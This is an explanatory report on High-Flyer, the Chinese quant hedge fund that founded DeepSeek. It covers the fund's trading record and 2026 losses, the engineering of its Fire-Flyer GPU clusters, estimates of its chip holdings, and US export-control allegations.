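# High-Flyer: the quantitative hedge fund behind DeepSeek

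## The hedge fund: its founders, its trading and its returns

High-Flyer (幻方量化) is a hedge fund in Hangzhou, China, that uses machine learning to choose which shares to buy and sell. In 2023 it set up DeepSeek, an AI company in the same city that builds large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research until June 2026, when DeepSeek first took money from outside investors.

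High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, or quant fund. Its staff build and supervise computerized statistical models that choose its trades. Investors compare such a fund's return with that of a share index, such as the CSI 500, which tracks 500 mid-sized Chinese companies. The difference is the fund's excess return, so a fund that gains 40% while its index gains 30% has an excess return of 10 percentage points. A drawdown is a fall from an earlier peak, so a fund that climbs from 100 to 125 and drops back to 100 has had a drawdown of 20%. A market-neutral product holds shares and bets against the index at the same time, so that market moves should cancel out and its return should depend only on stock picking.

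GPUs are chips that do many calculations in parallel, which makes them well suited to training AI models. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying thousands of them from the American company Nvidia in 2021, and acquaintances thought it was an odd hobby, according to Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, by which time High-Flyer already had about 10,000 GPUs.

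### The founders and the two founding dates

Liang earned his master's degree at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, where he had also studied electronic engineering. He and two fellow students began trading Chinese shares in 2008, according to Bloomberg's early 2025 profile, *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund*. Unlike most founders of Chinese quant funds, the three had never worked abroad or at a financial institution. They tried picking shares by judgement, then arbitrage (profiting from price gaps between related assets), and settled on a systematic approach in 2015.

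In 2013 Liang and Xu Jin, also from Zhejiang University, founded Hangzhou Yakebi Investment Management, according to *梁文锋带飞同学* (2026), an article by the venture-capital news outlet PEdaily (投资界). High-Flyer followed in June 2015.

Other accounts give 2016, and both dates have a basis because the business has two Chinese legal entities. High-Flyer says the national fund association has supervised Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management since 2015 and Ningbo High-Flyer Quant Investment Management Partnership since 2016.

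High-Flyer suspended co-founder Xu Jin in October 2023, citing damage to its reputation from a family matter, but Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China's quant hedge funds outperform* (2026) lists him as the manager of two strategies in 2025. Co-founder Zheng Dawei shared responsibility for AI with Li Huan, who co-founded the firm's technology arm. Chen Zhe is chief strategy officer, and Lu Zhengzhe, whom English-language reports often call Simon Lu, is chief executive.

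### How the trading works

Lu gave the fullest public account of the method in a June 2020 interview, published in English in Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*. The models use prices and trading volumes, economic and company fundamentals, and "alternative" data from other sources. From these, neural networks predict how each share's price will change over a set period. Software then assembles a portfolio from the predictions and places the orders. High-Flyer has no traditional portfolio managers. Instead, separate teams handle stages such as finding signals, training networks or controlling risk.

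A factor is any measurable property of a share that helps predict its return, and price and volume matter most. Suppose that shares that drop sharply on heavy trading tend to recover a little over the next few days. A fund whose model detects this pattern buys after the drop and sells during the recovery. Each trade earns very little, so the fund makes its money by repeating it across many shares. According to Lu, such patterns survive in China because small private investors do much of the trading there and often trade on emotion. He expected the patterns to fade as professionals replaced these investors.

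The simplest model gives each factor a fixed weight and adds them up. A neural network can also detect when one factor matters only in combination with another. For example, heavy trading volume might matter only after a price fall. Until 21 October 2016, High-Flyer relied mainly on linear models and older machine-learning methods, running on ordinary processors. That day it took its first live share position from a deep-learning model running on GPUs. According to the firm's own timeline, almost all its strategies used AI by the end of 2017. Lu dated the full changeover to 2018, but that may only be because the products took longer to convert than the strategies.

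High-Flyer does some of its trading within a single day. Chinese rules forbid investors to sell shares on the day they buy them, so a fund first builds up a basket of shares, then on a later day sells some and buys them back at a lower price before the close. Lu called this a supplement to the main strategies.

Two remarks Lu made in 2020 help explain what happened later. A fund that trades too large a share of the market's volume moves prices against itself, and Lu estimated that High-Flyer's strategies could handle a little over 50 billion yuan at the turnover of the time. He also said that all the firm's products used the same stock-selection model. These included "index enhancement" products, which stay fully invested in shares and try to beat an index, and hedged products, which used derivatives to offset the market's moves. Both types held similar shares, so every client would be affected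 if the model did badly.

High-Flyer has not published its accounts, its factors, its network designs, how long it typically holds a position or how much it borrows. Data firms publish returns for only about ten products. High-Flyer and a sister company, Zhejiang Jiuzhang Asset Management, used 194 products between them to subscribe to a single share issue in July 2026, according to *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅). The averages below therefore cover only the products with published returns, which may not be representative of the rest.

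### The record from 2019 to 2025

The fund passed 10 billion yuan under management in 2019, and Lu put the figure above 20 billion in mid-2020. According to a company brochure from that year cited by Bloomberg, the flagship product beat the CSI 500 by a combined 120 percentage points over three years. Assets peaked in 2021 at more than 90 billion yuan according to Bloomberg, or more than 100 billion according to 虎嗅. Both figures are close to double the capacity Lu had estimated a year earlier, although trading in the market had also grown.

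High-Flyer apologised to investors in December 2021 after record drawdowns at some of its funds, saying "We feel deeply guilty." It said the AI had chosen sound shares but mistimed its trades, and had deepened the losses by taking on more risk during large market swings. It also conceded that assets had grown too quickly. The firm stopped taking new money and said it would shrink. Three months later, its head of marketing advised clients who could not stand the volatility to withdraw.

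In early 2024 shares in small Chinese companies collapsed, hurting the whole quant industry, as funds that had bought them with borrowed money all tried to sell at once. According to a March report in the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Pekingnology, High-Flyer's funds had lost an average of 9.5% since the start of the year. Their annualised return since 2016 was still 13%. On 19 February the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges froze the accounts of a rival, Ningbo Lingjun, for three days after it sold about $360 million of shares in under a minute while state-backed buyers were trying to hold the market up. Tighter rules on quant trading followed. High-Flyer had consistently beaten the CSI 300 index of large companies since 2018, but trailed it by about 4 points in the months after the crackdown.

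In October 2024 High-Flyer announced that it would close its market-neutral products, which had lost money in a sudden rally. These products hold shares and bet against the index, so they lose money when the index rises faster than their shares. From then on the firm sold only long-only products, which hold shares without betting against the market. By early 2025 it managed about 60 billion yuan.

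Hedgeweek reported that High-Flyer's funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025, second among large Chinese quant managers to Ningbo Lingjun, which gained over 70%. Long-only quant strategies as a group returned about 35%. High-Flyer had assets of more than 70 billion yuan in January 2026.

Much of the fund's longer-term return came from that one year. 虎嗅 gives an average return of 114% over five years. If that period ends in December 2025, excluding the last year leaves about 37% for the other four combined, or about 8% a year. This estimate is rough because the averages may not cover the same products, but it is far below what the fund's reputation in 2020 would suggest.

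### The falls of 2026

In July 2026 AI-related shares fell around the world. All nine High-Flyer products with published returns lost more than 20% that month, with the worst losing 22.15%, according to *幻方量化多只产品年内收益转负 9只产品7月跌幅超过20%* (2026), a news-agency report on the portal Eastmoney (东方财富网). That left eight of the nine down for the year and the ninth up 0.04%. The market's fall explains a good part of these losses. The CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, dropped nearly 20%, and long-only quant funds lost 17% on average, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026).

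October was nearly as bad. The financial reporter 杨 (2026), in *科技股急跌重挫私募*, found that five High-Flyer products fell between 18.75% and 19.59% that month. Several reports include one of them, a CSI 500 product called 信淮500指数专享19号7期, so its year can be pieced together. It lost more than a fifth in July and ended that month down 3.84% for the year, so it must have been up at least 20% at the end of June. By the end of September it was up about 1% for the year. It then lost 19.59% in October, which left it down 18.61% for the year and roughly a third below its level at the end of June.

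High-Flyer also did somewhat worse than its peers. One of its CSI 1000 products fell more than 19% in October, compared with 16.7% for funds of that type, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026).

The most recent figures come from weaker evidence. 金融界's *李蓓业绩差？* (2026), a blog post that the finance portal JRJ republished on 29 November, reported that High-Flyer's products were generally down more than 20% for the year. It relies on screenshots and investors' comments. It also came out before fund values that included 27 November were available, and it says the CSI 1000 rose more than 8% that day. A fund that was down 20% and matched that rise would start December down about 14%.

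Long-standing clients may still have large gains. An earlier post on the same portal, 金融界's *太惨烈！幻方也撑不住了，小盘策略单周净值暴跌10%，发生了什么* (2026), describes a High-Flyer small-company product that lost 10% in the last week of October but was up 520% over eight years.

### Why similar models fell together

Rival funds with separate staff and secret code lost money in the same weeks. Managers and analysts traced the losses to the first half of the year, when technology companies and small companies did best and models that buy rising shares, a factor called momentum, bought heavily into both. According to *超额收益大缩水，3万亿量化私募求解阿尔法困局* (2026), a China Securities Journal survey of quant firms, apparent skill in picking shares overlapped heavily with a simple bet on technology. The funds with the highest excess returns before July lost the most afterwards.

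Quant funds normally spread their risk over many factors, expecting some to do well when others do badly. But when the market turned in July, momentum, volatility, liquidity and short-term reversal all did badly at once, a fund-of-funds manager, Li Chunyu, told 梁 (2026) in *百亿量化私募产品净值集体下挫，幻方量化多只产品单周回撤超15%*. Firms had trained similar factors on similar data, so their models produced similar sell signals. The selling pushed prices down, which triggered more selling. Long-only quant funds also stay almost fully invested, so they had little cash to soften the fall.

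The size of the industry made this worse. Chinese quant funds now manage more than 3 trillion yuan, and over a trillion had flowed into their share strategies in the previous year and a half. When trading volumes shrank in the autumn, adjusting a portfolio cost more, and strategies that rely on price and volume signals, as High-Flyer's do, suffered first.

Most of the people who blame crowding run or sell quant funds, and crowding is a more comfortable explanation for them than a bad model. Still, there is evidence that the general market did not cause all of the losses. Market-neutral funds, whose returns should not depend on the index's direction, lost 3% to 5% in October. The High-Flyer product whose year is traced above had an excess return of minus 10.85% for July by the middle of the month, so its stock picking lost money on top of what the index lost. Dayan Capital told the China Securities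 Journal that the indices rose in October while most shares fell, but that account is hard to square with the CSI 300 having its worst month in more than a decade.

### What a good year could pay for

A fund's gains belong to its clients, and the company that manages it keeps only the fees. Press accounts sometimes attribute the gains to the company's owners instead. When the memory-chip maker ChangXin listed in Shanghai in July 2026, High-Flyer and Jiuzhang products bought about 175 million yuan of its shares and soon had a paper profit of 924 million. Huxiu (虎嗅) credited 724 million of that to Liang personally, in proportion to his stakes in the two management companies (76% and 85%). But most of the profit belonged to other investors, unless Liang was also the main investor in those products.

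High-Flyer's fee terms and accounts are not public, so the following estimate of its fees is only an illustration. It assumes 70 billion yuan under management at the end of 2025, a gain of 56.6% over the year, no deposits or withdrawals, and the common charge of 1% of assets plus 20% of profits.

- Assets at the start of the year: 70 ÷ 1.566 = 44.7 billion yuan.
- Profit for clients: 70 − 44.7 = 25.3 billion.
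- Performance fee: 20% of 25.3 = 5.06 billion.
- Management fee: 1% of assets, so 0.45 billion on the opening figure or 0.7 billion on the closing one.
- Total: roughly 5.5 to 5.8 billion yuan.

At about 7 yuan to the dollar, that is $790 million to $820 million. Hedgeweek cites industry estimates of more than $700 million, also based on standard fees. Both figures depend on the same return and the same guess about fees, so their agreement does little to confirm either one.

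The total depends heavily on that guess. If 30 points of the year's gain came from the index and clients paid the 20% only on the excess, the total would drop to about 3 billion yuan. The assumption that clients neither added nor withdrew money is also doubtful. Bloomberg put assets at 60 billion yuan in early 2025, which would have grown to 94 billion at that rate of return, so either clients withdrew a lot of money during 2025 or one of the published asset figures is imprecise.

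Even the lower total is large compared with High-Flyer's past spending on computers. Its second GPU cluster, which held the 10,000 chips, cost 1 billion yuan. Lu said in 2020 that the firm put about 70% of its revenue into research and development. At that rate, 5.5 billion yuan of fees would provide almost 4 billion a year. But fees vary widely from year to year. In a losing year the firm normally earns no performance fee, and a 1% management fee on 70 billion yuan brings in only 700 million. DeepSeek's first outside funding round was about 51 billion yuan, or roughly nine years of fees at the 2025 level.

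### Ubiquant and other rivals

Like High-Flyer, the Beijing quant fund Ubiquant built an AI laboratory. It did so in 2019 and early 2020, about when High-Flyer was registering its AI company. Two former researchers at the American quant fund WorldQuant had founded Ubiquant in 2012. Ubiquant and High-Flyer competed for the same people. Ubiquant offered new graduates up to $300,000 a year, and High-Flyer offered deep-learning scientists up to 2 million yuan, nearly the same sum. Ubiquant has also had large losses, including a 39% fall in one of its offshore funds in January 2022.

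Ubiquant held up better than High-Flyer in 2026. According to the late-November post on 金融界, Ubiquant's index products were down about 10% for the year, half of High-Flyer's loss, and most of its market-neutral products were profitable. High-Flyer had given up market-neutral products two years earlier. Ningbo Lingjun, the only large quant manager to beat High-Flyer in 2025, also had a number of products down more than 20%.

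The bigger difference was the labs' purpose. Ubiquant built its lab to find new trading strategies. High-Flyer's AI company started with the same purpose, but Liang then bought far more computing power than the fund's trading seemed to need, and in 2023 he turned part of the operation into a company that does not trade shares.

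## The Fire-Flyer clusters: how 10,000 GPUs were made to work together

In his first public interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), Liang said High-Flyer went from one GPU to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. A commercial data centre housed the first few hundred, but it could not meet the firm's needs after that, so High-Flyer built its own server room.

Fire-Flyer I, the firm's first large cluster, began with 500 GPUs and grew to 1,100, at a cost of about 200 million yuan. High-Flyer retired it after 18 months. Fire-Flyer II followed in 2021, with a budget of 1 billion yuan and about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. That comes to roughly 180,000 yuan per GPU for the first cluster and 100,000 for the second, presumably including servers and networking.

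The 10,000 GPUs probably did not all arrive in 2021. According to High-Flyer's timeline, an expansion in 2022 doubled the cluster's capacity. The cluster ran 56.74 million GPU-hours of work that year, and on average at least 96% of its GPUs were occupied. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have run about 84 million GPU-hours in a year. The published total fits an average of about 6,700 GPUs, which is consistent with the cluster growing from 5,000 to 10,000 partway through the year.

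### What the chips were for

Liang told Yu that he bought the GPUs mainly out of curiosity about the limits of AI, and that pure quantitative investing would need "just a few cards". He traced the interest to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that revived neural-network research in 2012, and said it was clear after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computing power. He compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play it.

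Many outsiders assumed that the cluster was for predicting share prices, and the firm's own history partly supports them. According to its timeline, High-Flyer needed a cluster because its models had become too complex to train on one machine and its researchers wanted more training runs than its computers could handle. Liang also said that some of the research concerned finance, including whether one concise model could describe the whole market. So his phrase "a few cards" looks like an understatement. He used it in the month that High-Flyer named DeepSeek, while recruiting researchers who might not want to work for a trading firm.

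Still, trading does not easily explain a cluster this large. In the year of the expansion, High-Flyer gave 27% of the GPU-hours to "research support", describing them as idle capacity. Some of that probably went to outsiders, who could apply for accounts on Fire-Flyer II, according to High-Flyer's introduction to the service, *开始使用 hfai* (2022). The public code of High-Flyer AI, the firm's research arm, includes weather-forecasting models and a system that generates images from text, which has no obvious use in picking shares. High-Flyer has not said how it divided the other 73% between trading and other research.

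### A cheaper server and a smaller network

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), written by a team at DeepSeek that includes Liang, describes the second cluster in detail.

Nvidia sold the A100 in two forms. One was a module for machines such as its own DGX-A100, in which all eight GPUs exchange data directly at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The other was a card for PCIe, the standard expansion slot in ordinary servers. High-Flyer chose the card and put eight in each server. Compared with a DGX, each server had one network card instead of nine, half as many processor cores, and a quarter of the memory.

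Most of the work in training a neural network is matrix multiplication. In a test of this at 16-bit precision, the PCIe card performed 220 trillion operations per second, against 263 trillion for the DGX version. An and colleagues rated the card at 83% of the DGX version's speed, based on this test and a second at higher precision. The PCIe server cost 60% as much as the DGX, so it delivered 1.38 times the performance per yuan. It drew 2,500 watts, compared with 4,200 for the DGX.

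High-Flyer saved more on the network. It arranged 40-port switches in a two-layer "fat tree", where each lower switch connects 20 ports to servers and 20 to the upper layer to avoid congestion. Forty lower switches can serve 800 machines, but the cluster's 10,000 GPUs filled 1,250 servers, and it also had nearly 200 storage servers. High-Flyer built two separate trees, each with about 600 GPU servers, and joined them with a few links instead of adding the usual third layer of switches. Every storage server has two network cards, one for each tree. The scheduling software lets only one job at a time run across both trees, and only one pair of servers in that job communicates between the trees.

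The table gives the costs in the relative units that An and colleagues use.

| | High-Flyer's design | Same servers, three-layer network | DGX cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 122 | 200 | 1,320 |
| Network price | 350 | 600 | 4,000 |
| Server price | 11,250 | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Total price | 11,600 | 11,850 | 23,000 |

High-Flyer's design costs 11,400 units less than the DGX cluster. Cheaper servers account for 7,750 of that. Another 3,400 comes from connecting each server to the network once instead of eight times, and only 250 from the two-tree layout. With the network included, High-Flyer's cluster delivered 83% of the DGX cluster's speed at half the price, or about 1.65 times the performance per yuan.

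That 83% measures only calculation inside each GPU. In a large training job, the GPUs must also exchange data constantly, and High-Flyer had bought far less capacity for this exchange. It made up some of the difference with software written by several dozen of its own developers.

Running the cluster cost far less than building it. It drew a little over 3 megawatts, or about 26 million kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that is 16 million yuan a year, or 1.6% of the cluster's cost. Liang had put electricity and maintenance together at about 1% of the hardware cost, which seems slightly low but the right order of magnitude.

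### HFReduce: adding up on the CPU

The simplest way to train a model on many GPUs is to give each GPU a full copy of the model and different examples to work through. Each GPU then computes its own gradients, the numbers that indicate how to adjust every parameter. Before the next step, the GPUs must add up all their gradients and each receive the total. This operation, called allreduce, happens thousands of times in a training run.

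Nvidia's library for this, NCCL, passes the data between GPUs. High-Flyer wrote its own, HFReduce, which does the adding on the server's main processor, the CPU:

1. Each GPU copies its gradients to the server's main memory, in chunks.
2. The CPU adds together the matching chunks from all eight GPUs.
3. The servers combine their sums over the network. They form a tree, in which each server adds its own sum to those it receives and passes the result towards the root. The total then travels back down.
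4. Each server copies the total to its eight GPUs.

The steps overlap, so one chunk can cross the network while the CPU is adding up the next.

HFReduce moves arithmetic from the GPU to the much slower CPU because the PCIe connections were the bottleneck on these servers. When NCCL arranges *n* GPUs in a ring, each piece of data makes 2*n* − 1 hops, or almost two trips in and out for every GPU, while HFReduce needs one trip out and one back. The AMD processors that High-Flyer had bought also slowed NCCL. They lack a feature that speeds up direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, which limited such transfers to about 9 GB/s. High-Flyer's engineers worked this out with help from AMD and Nvidia. HFReduce avoids the problem by sending everything through main memory. It also leaves the GPU's calculating cores free, because separate copying hardware on the chip moves the data.

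An and colleagues tested HFReduce and NCCL on 186 mebibytes of data, using 16 to 1,440 GPUs. HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s, and NCCL reached 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s. Training VGG16, an older image-recognition network, took half as long with HFReduce. These results apply to High-Flyer's unusual servers. NCCL would not face the same bottleneck on a DGX, whose GPUs have fast direct links.

Memory speed sets the upper limit for HFReduce. For each byte of gradients on a GPU, the server's memory has to handle:

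- 8 writes, as the eight GPUs deliver their data
- 8 reads and 1 write, as the CPU adds them up
- 3 reads and 2 writes, for the exchange with other servers
- 2 reads, to return the total to the GPUs

That makes 24 operations. The memory can move about 320 GB/s in practice, so the limit is 320 ÷ 24 = 13.3 GB/s. The last item would take eight reads with ordinary copying, which would lower the limit to 10.7 GB/s. High-Flyer's method instead reads the data once for every four GPUs and keeps it in the CPU's cache while writing to them.

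An and colleagues expected about 12 GB/s after allowing for the network, but measured only a little over 8 GB/s. They traced the gap to two of the eight GPUs, which share one connection to the CPU. Each can send more than 27 GB/s alone, but the connection carries only about 37 GB/s for both, and less when data flows in both directions. The CPU cannot finish a sum until all eight GPUs have sent their data, so that pair slows down the whole server.

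### Storage, scheduling and failures

Training also requires a constant supply of data. High-Flyer's file system, 3FS, spreads its files over 180 storage servers with 16 solid-state drives each. It cuts every file into chunks and keeps copies of each chunk on different drives. A write has to reach every copy, but a read can use any of them, which spreads reads across all the drives. In theory, the network cards could deliver 9 terabytes per second; An and colleagues measured 8.

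Storage traffic and gradients travel over the same network, which saves money but risks congestion, especially when many storage servers send data to one machine at once. In 3FS, a storage server needs permission from the receiving machine before it sends, and that machine limits how many servers may send at a time. Each request takes a little longer, but total throughput stays high. High-Flyer also put the two kinds of traffic in separate lanes and switched off the network's standard congestion control, because its engineers could not find settings that suited both.

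The HAI Platform decides which jobs run. It assigns whole servers and can interrupt any job when a more urgent one needs them. The interrupted job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training, and later resumes from it. To save quickly, a job on *N* GPUs divides the checkpoint into *N* parts and each GPU writes one (小杞, 2022, *hfai.checkpoint*). Saving takes a few seconds, so jobs save every five minutes and lose at most five minutes of work when a machine breaks.

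An and colleagues report that this allows 99% utilization, close to the 96% occupancy in High-Flyer's timeline. Both figures seem to count GPUs that have been assigned a job, regardless of how hard they are working. The timeline also lists 1.35 million jobs for the year of the expansion, an average of 42 GPU-hours each, or about five hours on one eight-GPU server. So Fire-Flyer II spent most of its time as a shared machine for many small experiments and rarely, if ever, worked as a single 10,000-GPU computer.

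Failures were routine. Of the GPU error messages that An and colleagues logged over a year, 43% concerned NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct link between GPUs, and 33% were illegal memory accesses, which usually point to a bug in a user's program. Memory faults made up about 2%. Excluding NVLink, broken network links caused 30% of hardware faults. The hardest errors to deal with triggered no warning. A GPU would calculate wrongly, and a model's training would go off course for no visible reason. High-Flyer tests every server weekly and takes the faulty ones out of use.

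### Language models on a cluster built for smaller ones

Liang told Yu that GPT-3 had shown the need for computing power, but An and colleagues designed Fire-Flyer II mainly for models with under 1 billion parameters, such as image recognizers and early language models. These fit easily on one 40-gigabyte card, whereas GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and takes up close to a terabyte of GPU memory. The team left out NVLink at first to save money and avoid breakdowns.

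The designers' only provision for larger models was room to add NVLink later. When High-Flyer turned to large language models, it installed NVLink bridges, which connect two neighbouring cards at 600 GB/s. A large model may not fit on one GPU, and one solution is to split each layer across several, which must then constantly exchange results. The bridges made this practical for pairs of GPUs, whereas a DGX can do it across all eight. The bridges also raised HFReduce's speed above 10 GB/s, because each pair now adds its gradients together first and sends one set to the CPU instead of two. But they made the cluster less reliable, causing most of the NVLink errors in the failure log.

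Other ways of splitting a model need less communication. High-Flyer collected them in a training library called HaiScale, described in *haiscale* (小杞, 2022). One method gives each GPU a few of the model's layers and passes the data from one GPU to the next, like an assembly line. Each server's eight GPUs share one network card, so they would compete to send their results if they all reached the same stage at once. To avoid this, HaiScale puts the eight on separate assembly lines and staggers the timing.

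An and colleagues tested how well this worked as they added GPUs. If eight times as many GPUs make training eight times as fast, efficiency is 100%. Their main test used DeepSeekMoE-16B, a model with 16 billion parameters.

| GPUs | Seconds per training step | Speed-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.615 | 1 | 100% |
| 320 | 10.71 | 7.4 of a possible 8 | 93% |
| 640 | 6.535 | 12.2 of a possible 16 | 76% |

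The sharp drop at the end means the last 320 GPUs added much less than the ones before them. Even 640 GPUs are only about 6% of the cluster, so these results give little idea of how a job on several thousand would have run.

In a second test, on Meta's LLaMA-13B, the time per step fell from 64.118 seconds on 64 GPUs to 9.717 seconds on 512. Training was therefore 6.6 times as fast with eight times the GPUs, an efficiency of 82%. An and colleagues give 91%, which is probably an error, because the same calculation reproduces their figures for DeepSeekMoE exactly.

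DeepSeek trained its early models on Fire-Flyer II, but An and colleagues concluded that the design had reached the limit of what PCIe cards could do. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeekMoE consists of many smaller neural networks and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. These networks sit on different GPUs, so every GPU has to communicate with many others. For such models, An and colleagues planned a server with one network card per GPU, as in Nvidia's own machines. This would give up most of what Fire-Flyer II saved on its network.

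### What High-Flyer published

High-Flyer let outsiders use its tools before it let them see the code. It opened the cluster to applicants in April 2022, then released its hfai toolkit later that year and ran a series of lessons on it. The last lesson, *hfai 心法总章* (2022), was written in the style of a martial-arts manual. By December anyone could install HFReduce and HaiScale from the firm's server, although it is unclear whether High-Flyer ever released their source code. High-Flyer made the HAI Platform open source in 2023.

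3FS followed on 28 February 2025, according to TechSpot, this time under DeepSeek's name. DeepSeek's engineers had been using the system since at least 2019, four years before the company existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek brings disruption to AI-optimized parallel file systems*. DeepSeek's *open infra index*, a list of its releases, gives a reading speed equal to 7.3 terabytes per second on 180 servers, a little below the earlier figure. DeepSeek used 3FS for its V3 and R1 models, to supply training data and to store intermediate results that a model can reuse when it answers users. An and colleagues said that kind of reuse cut the cost of running a model about tenfold.

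High-Flyer announced HAI-LLM, its tool for training large language models, on its technical blog in June 2023. The tool appears to have stayed internal, and it is not among the research arm's best-known public projects.

Until the summer of 2023, High-Flyer's blog mostly taught people how to use the cluster. 小杞's *在 MM 系列框架上使用 FFRecord* showed how to pack thousands of images into one file that the storage system could read quickly. In *hfai.pl*, Freja adapted a popular training framework to save its work when the scheduler interrupted it. That summer, a few months after High-Flyer announced its move into large models, the blog turned to language models. The August post explained how Meta had labelled the data for its LLaMA-2 chatbot. September's covered continuous batching, a way to serve many users of a language model at once that can raise its output as much as 23-fold.

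## How many chips High-Flyer and DeepSeek hold, and what US officials allege

High-Flyer has described only one large stock of chips in detail, the A100s in Fire-Flyer II. DeepSeek's papers mention some newer chips, but neither company has published a total. Outside estimates of the total go up to 60,000, and US officials allege that some of the chips reached DeepSeek illegally. Whether they did depends on which chips DeepSeek has and when it got them, because the export rules have changed several times since 2022.

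### What a Chinese company could buy, and when

High-Flyer needed no US licence to buy A100s in 2021. The October 2022 rule introduced a licence requirement for the A100 and its successor, the H100, which was only just reaching customers. The rule did not affect chips already in China. High-Flyer seems to have finished its purchases shortly before the rule. If Fire-Flyer II grew from 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs in one step, the GPU-hours it ran in 2022 imply that the expansion happened around the end of August.

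The rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of their links to other chips, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links alone. Its H800, on sale in China from early 2023, calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the US government dropped the link-speed test, so the H800 needed a licence too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less calculating power but plenty of fast memory, which helps when a finished model is answering users. The Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, which could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*.

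In January 2026 the Commerce Department set terms for selling China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Exporters must certify that the chips will not serve military users. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also require a licence for export to China.

Another rule, announced on 16 November 2026, concerns data centres outside China. Chip sellers and data centres must now check whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, and sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.

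### One training run and the whole stock

In January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, many reports put the cost of building it at about $6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out the price of buying the chips, since the calculation assumed they were rented.

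Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to 虎嗅's report on DeepSeek's September 2025 paper in *Nature*. This figure is also based on rental prices, for about 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s. In material published with the paper, DeepSeek disclosed that it had also used A100s for preparatory experiments with a smaller model. Reuters said this was the first time DeepSeek had acknowledged owning A100s, but An and colleagues, writing for DeepSeek, had described a cluster of 10,000 of them a year earlier.

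These figures don't establish a maximum for how many chips DeepSeek has, because a company with 20,000 H800s could have trained V3 in the same way as one with 2,048.

The most influential estimate of the total is in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), which the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis published at the end of January 2025. It puts DeepSeek's access at around 50,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. Days earlier, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, had said on CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues rejected that claim. The difference matters because, if Wang were right, nearly the whole stock would be illegal.

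A US congressional report later gave the figure as 60,000, which is the same SemiAnalysis estimate with High-Flyer's A100s added.

| Chip | Estimated number | When Chinese companies could buy it without a US licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Early 2023 to October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Practically never |

By these numbers, High-Flyer and DeepSeek could have bought 50,000 of the 60,000 chips without a licence. Only the H100s suggest a breach of the rules, unless a supplier sold some of the others after the deadline for selling them without a licence. Patel and colleagues present the numbers as their belief and refer readers to their firm's model of the chip market for detail. The numbers include chips that the two companies share and use for trading as well as AI.

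Patel and colleagues put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. The server cost alone is nearly 300 times the headline cost of V3. At about 11 billion yuan, it is also probably more than High-Flyer earned in fees from 2021 to 2024. The fund managed perhaps 75 billion yuan on average in those years and returned roughly 8% a year, so on common fee terms it would have earned about 2 billion yuan a year, or 8 billion in all, before paying its staff. Liang may have made up the difference, since he had about 20 billion yuan of his own to put into DeepSeek in 2026. Otherwise, the companies rented some of the chips or the estimate is too high. Patel and colleagues were more confident that spending on GPUs had passed $500 million.

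### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

The congressional report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published in April 2025 by the US House's bipartisan Select Committee on China, called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security.

The committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently" restricted. Most of those chips were legal to export when Nvidia made them, and the licence requirement for the H20 was then only days old. The committee worded its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), less carefully. In it, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the chips "should never have ended up in CCP [Chinese Communist Party] hands".

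The committee's evidence of smuggling mostly concerned Singapore. It wrote that the authorities there had charged three people in connection with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the Reuters article it cited reported fraud charges, which other media had linked to Nvidia chips. The committee also pointed out that Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue had grown as China's fell, while shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. It asked whether Chinese buyers were diverting the rest. Nvidia said that it records revenue by where it sends the bill, often to subsidiaries of American customers, and that the goods go to other countries, not China. Billing in one country and shipping to another is common, but it does not rule out the chips being diverted after delivery.

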